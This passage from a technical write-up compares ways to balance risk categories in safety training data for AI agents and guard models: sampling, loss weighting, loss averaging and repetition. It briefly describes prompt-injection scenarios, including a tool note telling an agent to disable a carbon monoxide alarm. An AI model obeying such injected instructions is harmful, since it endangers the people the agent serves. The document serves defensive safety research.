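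A quota sets a number of scenarios that each category must reach, and it works best while the generator is still producing scenarios. The developer has to count only the scenarios that pass filtering. Suppose 80% of privacy scenarios pass but only 20% of physical safety scenarios do. Generating 1,000 of each would leave 800 privacy scenarios and 200 physical safety scenarios. To end up with 1,000 of each, the developer would need to generate 1,250 privacy scenarios and 5,000 physical safety scenarios.

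Power-law sampling changes how often training draws from each category without discarding anything. Developers of multilingual language models use it to keep rare languages from disappearing. If category $k$ has $n_k$ scenarios, its mixture weight is

$$p_k = \frac{n_k^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

The developer picks an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, raises each category's scenario count to that power, and divides by the sum of the results to get the category's weight. For each training example, the software picks a category according to these weights, then a random scenario from within it. An exponent of 1 keeps the pool's original shares, and an exponent of 0 gives every category an equal share.

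| Risk category | Scenarios | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 0.5 | Share at α = 0 | Uses per scenario at α = 0.5, in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy leakage | 5,000 | 50% | 35.5% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Financial harm | 2,500 | 25% | 25.1% | 20% | 1.0 |
| System damage | 1,500 | 15% | 19.4% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Misinformation | 900 | 9% | 15.0% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Physical safety | 100 | 1% | 5.0% | 20% | 5.0 |

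At α = 0.5, physical safety gets five times its pool share, and each of its scenarios appears about five times instead of 20. A developer can decide how much repetition is acceptable and choose the exponent accordingly.

A higher exponent also makes the mixture less sensitive to the taxonomy. Splitting a category into $m$ equal parts multiplies its weight relative to the others by $m^{1-\alpha}$. With ten parts, the factor is 10 at α = 0, about 3.2 at α = 0.5, and 1 at α = 1. At α = 0.5, splitting privacy would still reduce the share of physical safety from 5.0% to 2.8%, a large change from relabeling alone.

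An exponent of 0.5 is a compromise between the shares the generator produced and equal shares. This is a reasonable way to limit repetition, but the formula uses only the counts, so it doesn't account for how dangerous each category is.

All these methods get harder when scenarios have labels on several axes. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated pool of 10,815 records for training an agent guard model. The failure modes are evenly spread, with the ten most common each making up between 7.8% and 9.3% of the records, but the risk sources are heavily skewed. Indirect prompt injection accounts for 62.9% of the records, and malicious user instructions for 2.2%. Checking only the failure modes would miss this imbalance.

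One remedy is to adjust the weights until the first axis matches its target, then do the same for the second axis, and repeat until both are close to their targets. Survey statisticians call this raking. It can't fill an empty combination, though, and it may put very large weights on the few scenarios that are rare on both axes.

### Balancing in published projects

Several recent projects balanced their safety data, but they balanced different things.

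| Project | Model trained | What the developers controlled | What their comparisons varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG* | Agent guard model | Risk source, failure mode and harm, chosen independently | Finished models |
| *AgentDoG 1.5*, guard data | Agent guard model | Labels on each axis and their combinations | Finished models |
| *AgentDoG 1.5*, agent data | Policy model | Ratio of safety to benign data, about 1:2 | Whether to add safety data, and whether to filter it |
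| *DT-Guard* | Guard model for prompts and responses | Safe, unsafe and borderline shares; nine risk types | Intent labels, reasoning traces, training on hard examples |
| Zheng and colleagues | Agent guard model | Safe and unsafe examples; single steps and whole trajectories | Safe–unsafe balance, number of risk sources, types of example |
| *RUBAS* | Policy model | Combinations of risk category and failure pattern | Reward design and weights |

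None of these comparisons isolates the effect of balancing risk categories. A direct test would compare the same model trained on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same pool.

*AgentDoG* is designed to prevent imbalance at the planning stage. For each trajectory, its pipeline picks a risk source, a failure mode and a harm independently, and a language model then plans a task around them. There are 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 possible combinations, so 100,000 trajectories spread evenly would give each about 90. Picking the labels independently keeps the generator from overusing certain combinations, but it also produces some that are hard to turn into a believable story.

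Only about 52% of the trajectories passed quality control, and some were rejected because their content didn't match the planned labels. Labels that fit together awkwardly probably led to more rejections, so the dataset could be uneven even if the plan gave each combination the same count. The developers also deliberately kept some combinations rare, because unusual dangers can still be serious.

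*AgentDoG 1.5* used "soft balancing" for its guard data. The developers tracked individual labels and their combinations, down-sampled common categories when necessary, and kept rare cases if the trajectory clearly supported the label. They rejected strict uniformity because it could force them to keep unrealistic or badly labeled examples. That seems sensible, but the description gives no exponent, cap or target share, so another team couldn't reproduce the balance. A later selection step, which cut the set to about 1,000 examples, may also have changed the balance.

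The 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.4% on ATBench, a benchmark of agent trajectories, compared with 64.0% for its predecessor. Soft balancing could have contributed, but the base model, the reasoning examples and the selection of training data also changed, and the results don't separate the effects of these changes.

*DT-Guard* gives more exact targets, with safe, unsafe and borderline examples in a ratio of 5.5 : 4 : 0.5. The final 811,897 samples were 55.4% safe, 39.1% unsafe and 5.5% borderline. The ratio is meant to provide enough safe examples to limit false alarms and enough borderline ones to teach difficult distinctions. Some of the nine risk types remained much more common than others even after resampling.

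The data remained extremely uneven in a third kind of label, the user's intent, with only 1.35% of examples involving a jailbreak or another adversarial attack. The developers also tested training changes on the balanced data, which raised the average F1 score from 0.851 to 0.878. This gain doesn't measure the effect of balancing, since the data was balanced before the changes were tested.

*RUBAS* covers agents that take actions, using a grid of ten risk categories and six failure patterns, such as badly constructed tool arguments or excessive trust in a tool's response. If its 2,000 harmful and 235 sensitive scenarios were spread evenly, each cell would hold about 37. Dividing the six patterns into their 30 subtypes would reduce that to 7 or 8.

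Only 118 of the 2,353 training scenarios in *RUBAS* (about 5%) were benign, compared with nearly two-thirds of the agent fine-tuning trajectories in *AgentDoG 1.5*. Even with so few benign scenarios, Qwen3-8B's score on a function-calling benchmark fell only from 83.7% to 79.5% after *RUBAS* training, while its average risk score across four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. This suggests that a very uneven mixture can work for a policy model when the reward also covers helpfulness, although a function-calling benchmark is a limited test of over-refusal.

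With the same scenarios but simpler rewards, Qwen3-8B's average risk was 24.2% or 26.0%. The reward clearly mattered, but the experiments didn't vary the category counts. The fine-tuning experiments in *AgentDoG 1.5* have a similar limitation. Filtering out 12% of the safety trajectories lowered the model's score for carrying out harmful requests from 31.91% to 20.32%, but filtering may have changed both data quality and category shares.

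### What the StepGuard experiments isolate

Zheng and colleagues come closest to testing balance directly, although mostly between safe and unsafe examples. Their pool contained 7,907 safe records and 2,908 unsafe ones, roughly the ratio expected from their method, which generates three safe trajectories for each unsafe one. Two of these branch off just before the unsafe action, and the third is a harmless trajectory that uses the same tools. The team then drew 7,000 training examples, half safe and half unsafe. The 3,500 unsafe examples outnumber the unsafe records in the pool, so some records presumably supplied both a single-step and a whole-trajectory example.

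Equal counts did not produce equal accuracy. After supervised fine-tuning, the guard correctly judged 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. The team then compared several versions of reinforcement learning, including one that drew 70% safe examples and one that gave safe examples three times the weight of unsafe ones. Their own method, Balance-GRPO, leaves the draws alone and multiplies each training signal by two factors:

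$$A' = c\,\omega\,A$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, GRPO's relative score for an attempt. The factor $c$ gives more weight to the label (safe or unsafe) that is rarer in the current batch, and $\omega$ gives more weight to the label on which the guard is currently less accurate.

| Training | Accuracy on safe examples | Accuracy on unsafe examples | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
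| Ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 81.5% |
| GRPO with 70% safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% | 81.4% |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.2% |

Compared with ordinary GRPO, drawing more safe examples gained 9 points on safe cases and lost 12 on unsafe ones, with almost no change overall. The guard seems to have become more likely to label cases safe without getting better at distinguishing safe from unsafe. Balance-GRPO had a better tradeoff between the two, but its overall advantage was only 0.7 points. That advantage could be due to chance, because the team repeated its tests on a single trained guard rather than training several.

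The benefit was clearer when the guards supervised an agent. With a guard trained using Balance-GRPO instead of ordinary GRPO, and the same policy model, the agent completed 90.7% of legitimate tasks on AgentDojo, up from 85.3%, and 66.7% on AgentDyn, up from 60.0%. Attack success rose by 0.3 percentage points on both benchmarks.

Another experiment suggests that equal counts may be the wrong target in some cases. The team trained guards on batches with 25% or 75% safe examples, with and without the correction for label counts. The correction brought the two results closer together, as intended, but the uncorrected batches with 75% safe examples gave the highest accuracy, 84.0% compared with 83.3% with the correction. F1 scores were nearly identical. A guard that already raises too many false alarms may need more safe examples than unsafe ones, which would favor choosing the target based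 on the guard's current weakness.

The most relevant comparison for risk categories is between two guards trained on the same number of examples, one with examples from two risk sources and the other with examples from eight. On the six sources missing from its training data, the two-source guard was 74.9% accurate, compared with 76.8% for the eight-source guard and 49.6% for the untrained base model. Removing six categories therefore lowered accuracy on them by about two points, and small differences in their shares would presumably matter even less.

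The broader guard also did better, 82.2% to 76.3%, even on the two sources that made up all of the narrower guard's training data. Variety seems to have helped more than extra examples of the same kind. This supports keeping some examples from every category, but it doesn't support any particular set of shares.

Scarcity in one category appeared to matter in one test. StepGuard was relatively weak on openly harmful requests, and malicious instructions had been the rarest risk source in the pool. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful intent from another project raised the F1 score on the relevant benchmark by 7.8 points. Because the additions increased both the category's share and the total amount of data, the result is more direct evidence for collecting more examples in a weak category than for changing the shares.

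### Balancing by type of response

Category labels describe the danger, but training also depends on how the example response handles it. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, using LLaMA 2 7B as a chat model without tools. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples, chosen in several ways from a pool of 2,483.

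One method picked safety examples at random, and another picked equal numbers from each harm category. A method called behavior-aware sampling also took the type of response into account. A classifier sorted the examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests worked best, so the researchers also tried picking equal numbers of these refusals from each harm category.

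The table shows average harmfulness on 700 harmful prompts, on a scale from 0 to 4. Without any safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random | Equal per category | Equal per category, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
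| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Pham and colleagues' conclusion that category diversity is crucial. Balancing by category did at least as well as random selection at every size, but the intervals always overlap. On a separate test with adversarial prompts, it did slightly worse than random selection at 350 examples. Adding data had a far larger effect. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the score by 0.53, while balancing the 150 examples lowered it by 0.16.

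Choosing refusals helped most when there were few examples. With 100 examples, balancing the categories alone improved the score by 0.02, and restricting the balanced set to refusals improved it by another 0.23. The comparison didn't include a set of randomly chosen refusals, so we can't tell from it whether balancing still helps when every example is a refusal. The scores are also averages over all harm categories, so a large gain in a rare category might barely change them.

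The choice of examples within a category can also matter. Pham and colleagues also selected each category's most typical examples, those closest to its average in a numerical representation of meaning. With 100 examples, this scored 1.52, much better than random selection. With 1,000, it scored 0.60, slightly worse than random, perhaps because typical examples resemble each other. These are single runs, so the pattern is tentative.

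Copying the preference for refusals would risk making agents over-refuse. An agent also has more ways to respond safely than a chat model. It can refuse the whole task, ignore an injected instruction and carry on, ask for confirmation, or check a suspicious result with another tool. If nearly all 2,500 financial scenarios in the invented pool ended with the agent refusing a payment, equal category shares would still give it very little practice in making legitimate payments safely.

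A more useful count would therefore group examples by both risk category and type of safe response, and include harmless tasks that use the same tools. When Zheng and colleagues included such tasks in their guard model's training data, keeping the total number of examples fixed, its F1 score on a benchmark of harmful requests rose from 69.2 to 75.2, probably because the presence of a sensitive tool was no longer enough to indicate danger.

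## Weighting the loss and changing the sampling

A developer who has chosen a target share for each category can reach it with the scenarios already in the pool in two ways. Loss weighting draws scenarios in their pool proportions and multiplies the loss on each one by a weight set by its category. Resampling draws scarce categories more often and leaves the loss unchanged. The two methods have the same effect on average but can produce quite different models, though papers often treat them as interchangeable.

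### Why the two are equal on average

A gradient describes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and every training step moves the parameters against it. Let $f_k$ be the pool share of category $k$, $p_k$ its target share, and $g_k$ the average gradient over its scenarios. Loss weighting draws category $k$ with probability $f_k$ and multiplies the loss by $w_k = p_k / f_k$, so the expected gradient is

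$$\sum_k f_k \cdot \frac{p_k}{f_k} \cdot g_k = \sum_k p_k\, g_k$$

Resampling draws category $k$ with probability $p_k$ and applies no multiplier, which gives $\sum_k p_k\, g_k$ directly.

If $K$ categories should have equal shares of a pool of $N$ scenarios, then $p_k = 1/K$ and $f_k = n_k/N$, so the weight is $N/(K n_k)$. For physical safety in the invented pool, the weight is 10,000/(5 × 100) = 20. In 10,000 draws, the agent therefore trains on each physical safety scenario about once with 20 times the usual loss if we weight the loss, or about 20 times with the usual loss if we change the sampling.

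The proof covers only a single step from fixed parameters, but over a whole run the model changes between one appearance of a scenario and the next. The proof also assumes that the software divides a batch's loss by the number of examples. Some software divides by the sum of the weights in the batch instead, so the weight cancels out when a batch has only one example.

### Rare large steps

Training estimates the expected gradient from small batches, and loss weighting makes that estimate noisier. A batch of 32 drawn from the invented pool in its original proportions has a 72% chance of containing no physical safety scenario. When one appears, its weight of 20 gives it about 44% of the batch's total loss weight. Under equal-share sampling, a batch contains six or seven physical safety scenarios on average, each with a weight of 1.

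If gradients are about the same size in every category, the average squared gradient under loss weighting is larger than under resampling by a factor of

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k^2}{f_k}$$

For equal shares in the invented pool, this comes to about 5, and physical safety accounts for four-fifths of it. The comparison can reverse if the rare category's gradients are tiny, but then the model has little left to learn from that category.

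An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, showed that this noise can change which solution training reaches. They built a one-parameter problem with a good solution and a worse one. The group that favors the good solution should count for 60% of the loss but makes up only 10% of the data. At a learning rate of 0.5, training that started near the good solution jumped to the worse one within a few steps with loss weighting, but stayed near the good one with resampling. Their stability condition simplifies to $\eta \leq 2/w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the weight on the scarce group. Here $w$ is 6, so loss weighting needs a learning rate below about 0.33, while resampling is stable up to 2. A weight of 20 would lower the limit for loss weighting to 0.1.

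Real models have far more than one parameter, so An and colleagues also tested small neural networks. One network predicted which bank customers would open a deposit account, from data with 4,640 customers who did and 36,548 who didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with loss weighting and 0.952 with resampling, averaged over ten runs. They used the optimizer's default settings throughout, and a lower learning rate might have helped loss weighting.

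In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared loss weighting with resampling. They trained translation models on 600,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs alongside 40 million or more English–Czech or English–French pairs. The variance of the gradient's size was 2.25 with loss weighting and 0.62 with resampling. Models learned faster with resampling in every comparison, especially when the correction was large, but with enough training both methods reached the same validation loss. Strong resampling also caused overfitting on Romanian in some runs, which the next section discusses.

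Most fine-tuning runs also use gradient clipping, which scales any gradient larger than a set limit down to that limit. Clipping can undo most of a loss weight. Suppose each batch holds one scenario, every unweighted gradient has size 1, and the limit is also 1. A privacy gradient, with a weight of 0.4, passes through unchanged, but a physical safety gradient, with a weight of 20, is cut from 20 to 1. Physical safety then contributes about 1.5% of the total gradient size instead of the intended 20%. Larger batches reduce the effect, but batches that contain a heavily weighted scenario are still the most likely to exceed the limit. Resampling avoids this problem because it doesn't scale up any single gradient.

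Adaptive optimizers such as Adam weaken the effect of loss weights in a different way. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. If a parameter matters only for physical safety scenarios, multiplying their loss by 20 makes both the gradient and the divisor 20 times larger, so the update barely changes. Drawing those scenarios 20 times as often moves the parameter further, but only by a factor of about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, in the simplest case. For parameters that all categories share, a loss weight still changes which category has the most influence.

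A developer can also split the correction between sampling and loss weighting. Power-law sampling with an exponent of 0.5 gives physical safety 5% of the draws, and a loss weight of 4 then brings it to 20% of the loss. This limits repetition and cuts the variance factor from about 5 to 1.5.

### Standard formulas for loss weights

The inverse-frequency weight $N/(K n_k)$ is the most common choice. Like any equal-share target, it treats all categories as equally important. It also treats every scenario within a category as equally useful.

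Scenarios from a generator often resemble each other, so the 5,000th privacy scenario probably teaches less than the 50th. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) accounts for this by replacing the count with an effective number:

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

The first example in a category adds 1 to $E_n$, the second adds $\beta$, the third adds $\beta^2$, and so on. Each category's weight is proportional to $1/E_n$. With $\beta = 0$ every category has the same weight, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency. The weights in the table are scaled to average 1 over the invented pool.

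| Risk category | Scenarios | Inverse frequency | Effective number, β = 0.999 | Effective number, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy leakage | 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Financial harm | 2,500 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| System damage | 1,500 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation | 900 | 2.2 | 1.37 | 0.99 |
| Physical safety | 100 | 20 | 8.6 | 1.6 |

The result depends heavily on $\beta$, which is hard to choose because it stands for how much scenarios overlap. A single value for the whole pool also assumes that every category is equally repetitive. If 5,000 privacy scenarios come from many templates and 100 physical safety scenarios come from only three, the formula overestimates how varied the physical safety scenarios are.

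Focal loss ignores counts and looks at how well the model does on each example. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the extra factor is 0.01 for an example where the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 0.81 for one where it assigns 10%. The formula suits guard models, which choose between a few labels. In a policy model, it would apply to each token, and a token can be improbable just because there are several good ways to phrase the same thing.

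Poor labels cause problems for all three formulas. Suppose the pool contains 600 physical safety scenarios, but a classifier recognized only 100 and labeled the other 500 as system damage. Inverse-frequency weighting then gives the 100 a weight of 20 and the 500 a weight of 1.3. The formula corrects a shortage that exists only in the labels, and effective-number weights do the same to a lesser extent.

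Upweighting a rare category does more harm when some of its demonstrations are bad. If 30 of the 100 physical safety trajectories show the agent doing something dangerous, they make up 0.3% of the pool, but a weight of 20 raises them to 6% of the loss. Effective-number weights at β = 0.999 still raise them to 2.6%, because the formula discounts repeated examples but not incorrect ones.

Focal loss can give mislabeled examples a large weight even in a large category. If a guard model correctly gives a wrong label a probability of 5%, focal loss multiplies that example's loss by 0.90, compared with 0.0025 for a correct label given 95%. High loss can mean that an example is either hard or bad, and *ToReMi* (2025), a method for weighting pretraining data, notes that researchers use it to look for both. According to the review in *DataFlex* (2026), some methods give high-loss examples more weight,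 while others compare each example's gradient with a trusted validation set to find mislabeled examples and give them less. For a category of 100 scenarios, reading all of them is probably less work than using either kind of method.

Even with good labels, a loss weight may mainly shift a classifier's threshold, as fixed weights seemed to do in Zheng and colleagues' guard model. This shift can be useful for filtering data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) gave extra weight to harmful examples when training classifiers to screen pretraining text, and accepted a lower overall F1 score to catch more harmful text.

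### When loss weights fade

The best-known objection to loss weights comes from Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the model classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had nearly disappeared, and changing the weights altered predictions no more than changing the random seed did. Models with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their seed.

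This happens because a large network can fit every training example. Once it classifies them all correctly, there is no trade-off between errors on cats and errors on dogs for the loss weights to change. Earlier theory had shown that training a simple linear classifier settles on the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. That boundary depends on where the closest examples lie, not on how heavily they are weighted. By the same reasoning, repeating an example makes no difference in the long run, because the copies lie in the same place. But when Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the model's predictions shifted toward the other, and adding loss weights didn't restore the balance.

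They saw the same fading in BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases. But the most extreme weightings took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, and people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, also preserved some of the weighting's effect.

Later work mostly explained this finding or narrowed its scope. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why the effect of weighting fades. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) showed that this fading depends on the loss function. The usual cross-entropy loss on an example shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident, but if the loss shrinks more slowly, the weights keep their influence even after the model fits every training example.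 *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyzed a small model in which extra weight on minority classes helps early in training, consistent with Byrd and Lipton's observations.

An agent's supervised fine-tuning is usually short, and a policy model rarely reaches zero loss on free-form text, so loss weights probably keep some of their effect. They are most likely to lose it in a small category that the model can memorize, which is also where developers use the largest weights.

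Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared resampling with discarding data. They call the resampling "reweighting", but it changes how often training draws each example, not the loss. They used two image datasets and two text datasets. In each, a shortcut such as recognizing water birds by the water behind them works for most examples but fails for a minority. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, with five runs per combination, and measured accuracy on the worst group.

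| Method | Average worst-group accuracy | Change with weak regularization and no early stopping | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 73.5% | −9.4 | 39 |
| Equal-share sampling of groups | 78.4% | −12.0 | 33 |
| Discarding data until groups are equal | 78.8% | −1.5 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | −10.3 | 39 |

Group DRO, the worst-category method covered later, led only because of its results on a single dataset. Discarding data worked about as well as resampling and was much less sensitive to the training settings. On the bird images, discarding left 56 examples in each of four groups, or 224 out of 4,795, and still gave the highest worst-group accuracy of any method, 89.1%.

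A cap of 100 per category would leave about the same fraction of the invented pool, but the result doesn't transfer easily. Discarding data breaks a shortcut that the large groups reinforce, and *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical account of when this helps. Privacy scenarios don't obviously teach an agent a shortcut that makes it dangerous around machinery. The bird classifier also chose between only two answers, while an agent has to learn many kinds of safe behavior, so losing variety would probably hurt the agent more.

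Group labels mattered most for choosing between finished models. When Idrissi and colleagues picked settings by average instead of worst-group accuracy, accuracy on the worst group fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, much more than any balancing method raised it.

### Recent comparisons

No single method has worked best across newer experiments. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) trained image classifiers on data in which one of two classes made up 5% or 1% of the examples. Loss weighting beat oversampling, undersampling and focal loss throughout. The researchers suspect that oversampling failed because it repeated a few examples so often that the model overfitted.

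*LaSeR* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model both to reason and to judge its own answers. Weighting the loss by class made those judgments less biased toward the more common verdict, and reasoning accuracy stayed high.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, compared weighting the loss with changing the sampling, although in pretraining. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on the mathematics loss raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Changing the proportions of the data instead gave worse combinations of the two scores over much of the range, though an even split gave the highest mathematics score.

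Most of these results come from single runs, and mathematics data was not scarce, at 3.75 billion tokens. A weight of 2 also causes far less noise than a weight of 20. The result suggests that modest loss weights can work well when a category has plenty of varied data, but the categories developers want to rebalance rarely do.

None of these experiments fine-tuned an agent. AutoMixAlign, discussed under worst-category objectives, compared adaptive versions of reweighting and resampling in preference training. For a scarce category of agent scenarios, the evidence leans toward resampling moderately and using loss weights for the rest of the adjustment, mainly because clipping and adaptive optimizers interfere with large weights.

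### Long trajectories

When an agent trains on a scenario, the model has a loss on every token it writes, and the software has to combine these losses into one number. Suppose that misinformation trajectories each contain 500 tokens written by the model and system damage trajectories each contain 5,000. A batch with ten of each is balanced by count, but it has 5,000 misinformation tokens and 50,000 system damage tokens.

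If the software averages over all tokens, system damage makes up 91% of the loss. If it averages within each trajectory first and then over trajectories, the split is even. A third option is to average within each category and then over categories, which matters when the categories have different numbers of trajectories.

| Normalization | Share of loss from long trajectories: 10 short, 10 long | Share of loss from long trajectories: 15 short, 5 long | Weight of one short-trajectory token relative to a long-trajectory token, second batch |
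|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 91% | 77% | 1 |
| Per trajectory | 50% | 25% | 10 |
| Per category | 50% | 50% | 3.3 |

Trajectory length can also greatly change the effect of a loss weight. With per-token averaging, a weight of 20 gives physical safety its intended 20% of the loss only if trajectories are equally long in every category. If physical safety trajectories have 5,000 tokens and all others have 500, its share is 71%. If the lengths are reversed, its share is 2.4%.

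Averaging the loss per category within each batch brings back the rare large steps. If a batch of 32 contained only one physical safety trajectory, that trajectory would receive the category's full share of the loss. Calculating each category's weight from token counts over the whole pool is safer, as is sampling categories evenly and averaging per trajectory.

Developers have used both per-token and per-trajectory averaging in supervised fine-tuning. *LongAlign* (2024), a method for training chat models on long inputs, gave every example equal weight regardless of length. *LongWriter* (2024) found that equal weight per example hurt a model meant to write very long texts, and averaged over tokens instead. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a model for text and images, divides each example's total loss by the square root of its length, a compromise between the two. In the batch with ten trajectories of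 each length, this would give the long trajectories 76% of the loss.

For safety data, the choice of averaging method also affects the balance between refusing and completing tasks. A refusal may take 100 tokens, while completing the task safely takes 5,000. With per-trajectory averaging, each token of the refusal has 50 times the weight of a token in the completed task. This could push an agent toward over-refusal, but per-token averaging could just as plausibly give it too little training on when to refuse.

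In reinforcement learning, failed attempts are often longer than successful ones. GRPO centers its scores so that good and bad attempts at a prompt cancel out. *SPO++* (2026), which trains agents, shows that averaging over tokens upsets this balance. Suppose ten successful attempts have 500 tokens each and a score of +1, and ten failed attempts have 5,000 tokens each and a score of −1. The scores average zero over attempts but −0.82 over tokens, so most of the update goes into making the failed attempts less likely. *SPO++* therefore centers the scores over tokens.

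*EviRover* (2026) points out that a few long attempts can also dominate an update. Those 20 attempts are statistically equivalent to only 12 equally weighted ones by the usual formula, $1/\sum q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is each attempt's share of the weight. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a training framework for agents, found that per-token averaging could become unstable late in training when a batch contained many long failures. Its developers prefer to average within each complete attempt. They also warn against averaging over pieces of an attempt, because software sometimes splits attempts for incidental technical reasons that can affect the number of pieces.

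Per-trajectory averaging is also biased, because it rewards short successes more strongly per token and penalizes long failures less (*ARLArena*, 2026). An agent that spends 50 steps working toward a dangerous action would get a weaker correction at each step than one that acts dangerously immediately. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) found per-token averaging slightly better and more stable in its own experiments, so neither method is always better.

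The way a training run averages the loss may differ from the setting in its configuration file. Long trajectories use so much memory that developers often process a batch in small pieces and add up the gradients. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that this can reverse the balance between short and long examples. If each piece holds one trajectory and the software averages over the tokens in each piece, a run set to per-token averaging will average per trajectory instead. A developer can catch this by logging each category's actual share of the loss weight during training and comparing it with the target.

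## Repeating rare scenarios or generating new ones

With equal shares, the invented pool's 100 physical safety scenarios have to fill 2,000 of every 10,000 draws. A developer can use each scenario 20 times, or generate 1,900 more and use all 2,000 once. (A loss weight can replace the copies, but it doesn't add any scenarios either.)

Suppose that in one of the 100 scenarios, an agent runs a building's heating. The user asks it to cut overnight costs, and a tool returns a maintenance note with an instruction to switch off the carbon monoxide alarm. The safe response is to turn down the heating and leave the alarm on. After 20 repetitions, the agent will probably do this reliably in this building. It may have learned that the alarm protects people, or only that notes with this wording are suspicious. Either lesson produces the right action in this scenario, so more repetition can't correct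 the wrong one.

New scenarios can correct it if they change the details that the agent might be relying on. But a generator that works from the 100 originals may produce 1,900 near-copies, which would have much the same effect as repeating the originals and would also add errors. At the roughly 52% pass rate in *AgentDoG*, the developer would need to generate about 3,650 scenarios to keep 1,900, and some bad ones would still get through. If 5% of the new scenarios presented unsafe behavior as safe, there would be 95 bad demonstrations, nearly as many as the 100 originals. Checking 1,900 scenarios would also take much more work than carefully reading 100, which one person can do.

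### How quickly repeated data loses value

The best-known measurements come from pretraining. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models while varying how often each one saw the same text. Up to about four passes, repeated text was almost as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion tokens once. After that, the value of repetition fell, roughly following the formula

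$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the amount of unique data, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $D'$ is the amount of fresh data that would be worth the same. The estimated value of $R^*$ is about 15. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes the same law as a sum in which each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. With $R^* = 15$, that fraction is about 6%.

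Nobody should expect a constant from pretraining to hold for agent scenarios, but it gives a sense of scale. For the 100 physical safety scenarios, it would imply:

| Uses per scenario | Draws | Equivalent number of fresh scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | 450 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,180 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 1,570 |

However often the developer repeated them, the 100 scenarios would never be worth more than 1,600 fresh ones.

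The formula can't describe repetition that makes a model worse. In some of the most repetitive runs, such as those with 44 passes, the loss rose partway through training, and the formula predicted too low a loss. Muennighoff and colleagues also repeated their whole dataset, while a developer who rebalances a pool repeats only a small part of it. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeating a subset of the pretraining data could harm a model. The overfitting on Romanian in *Upsample or Upweight?* also came from repeating one small part of the data.

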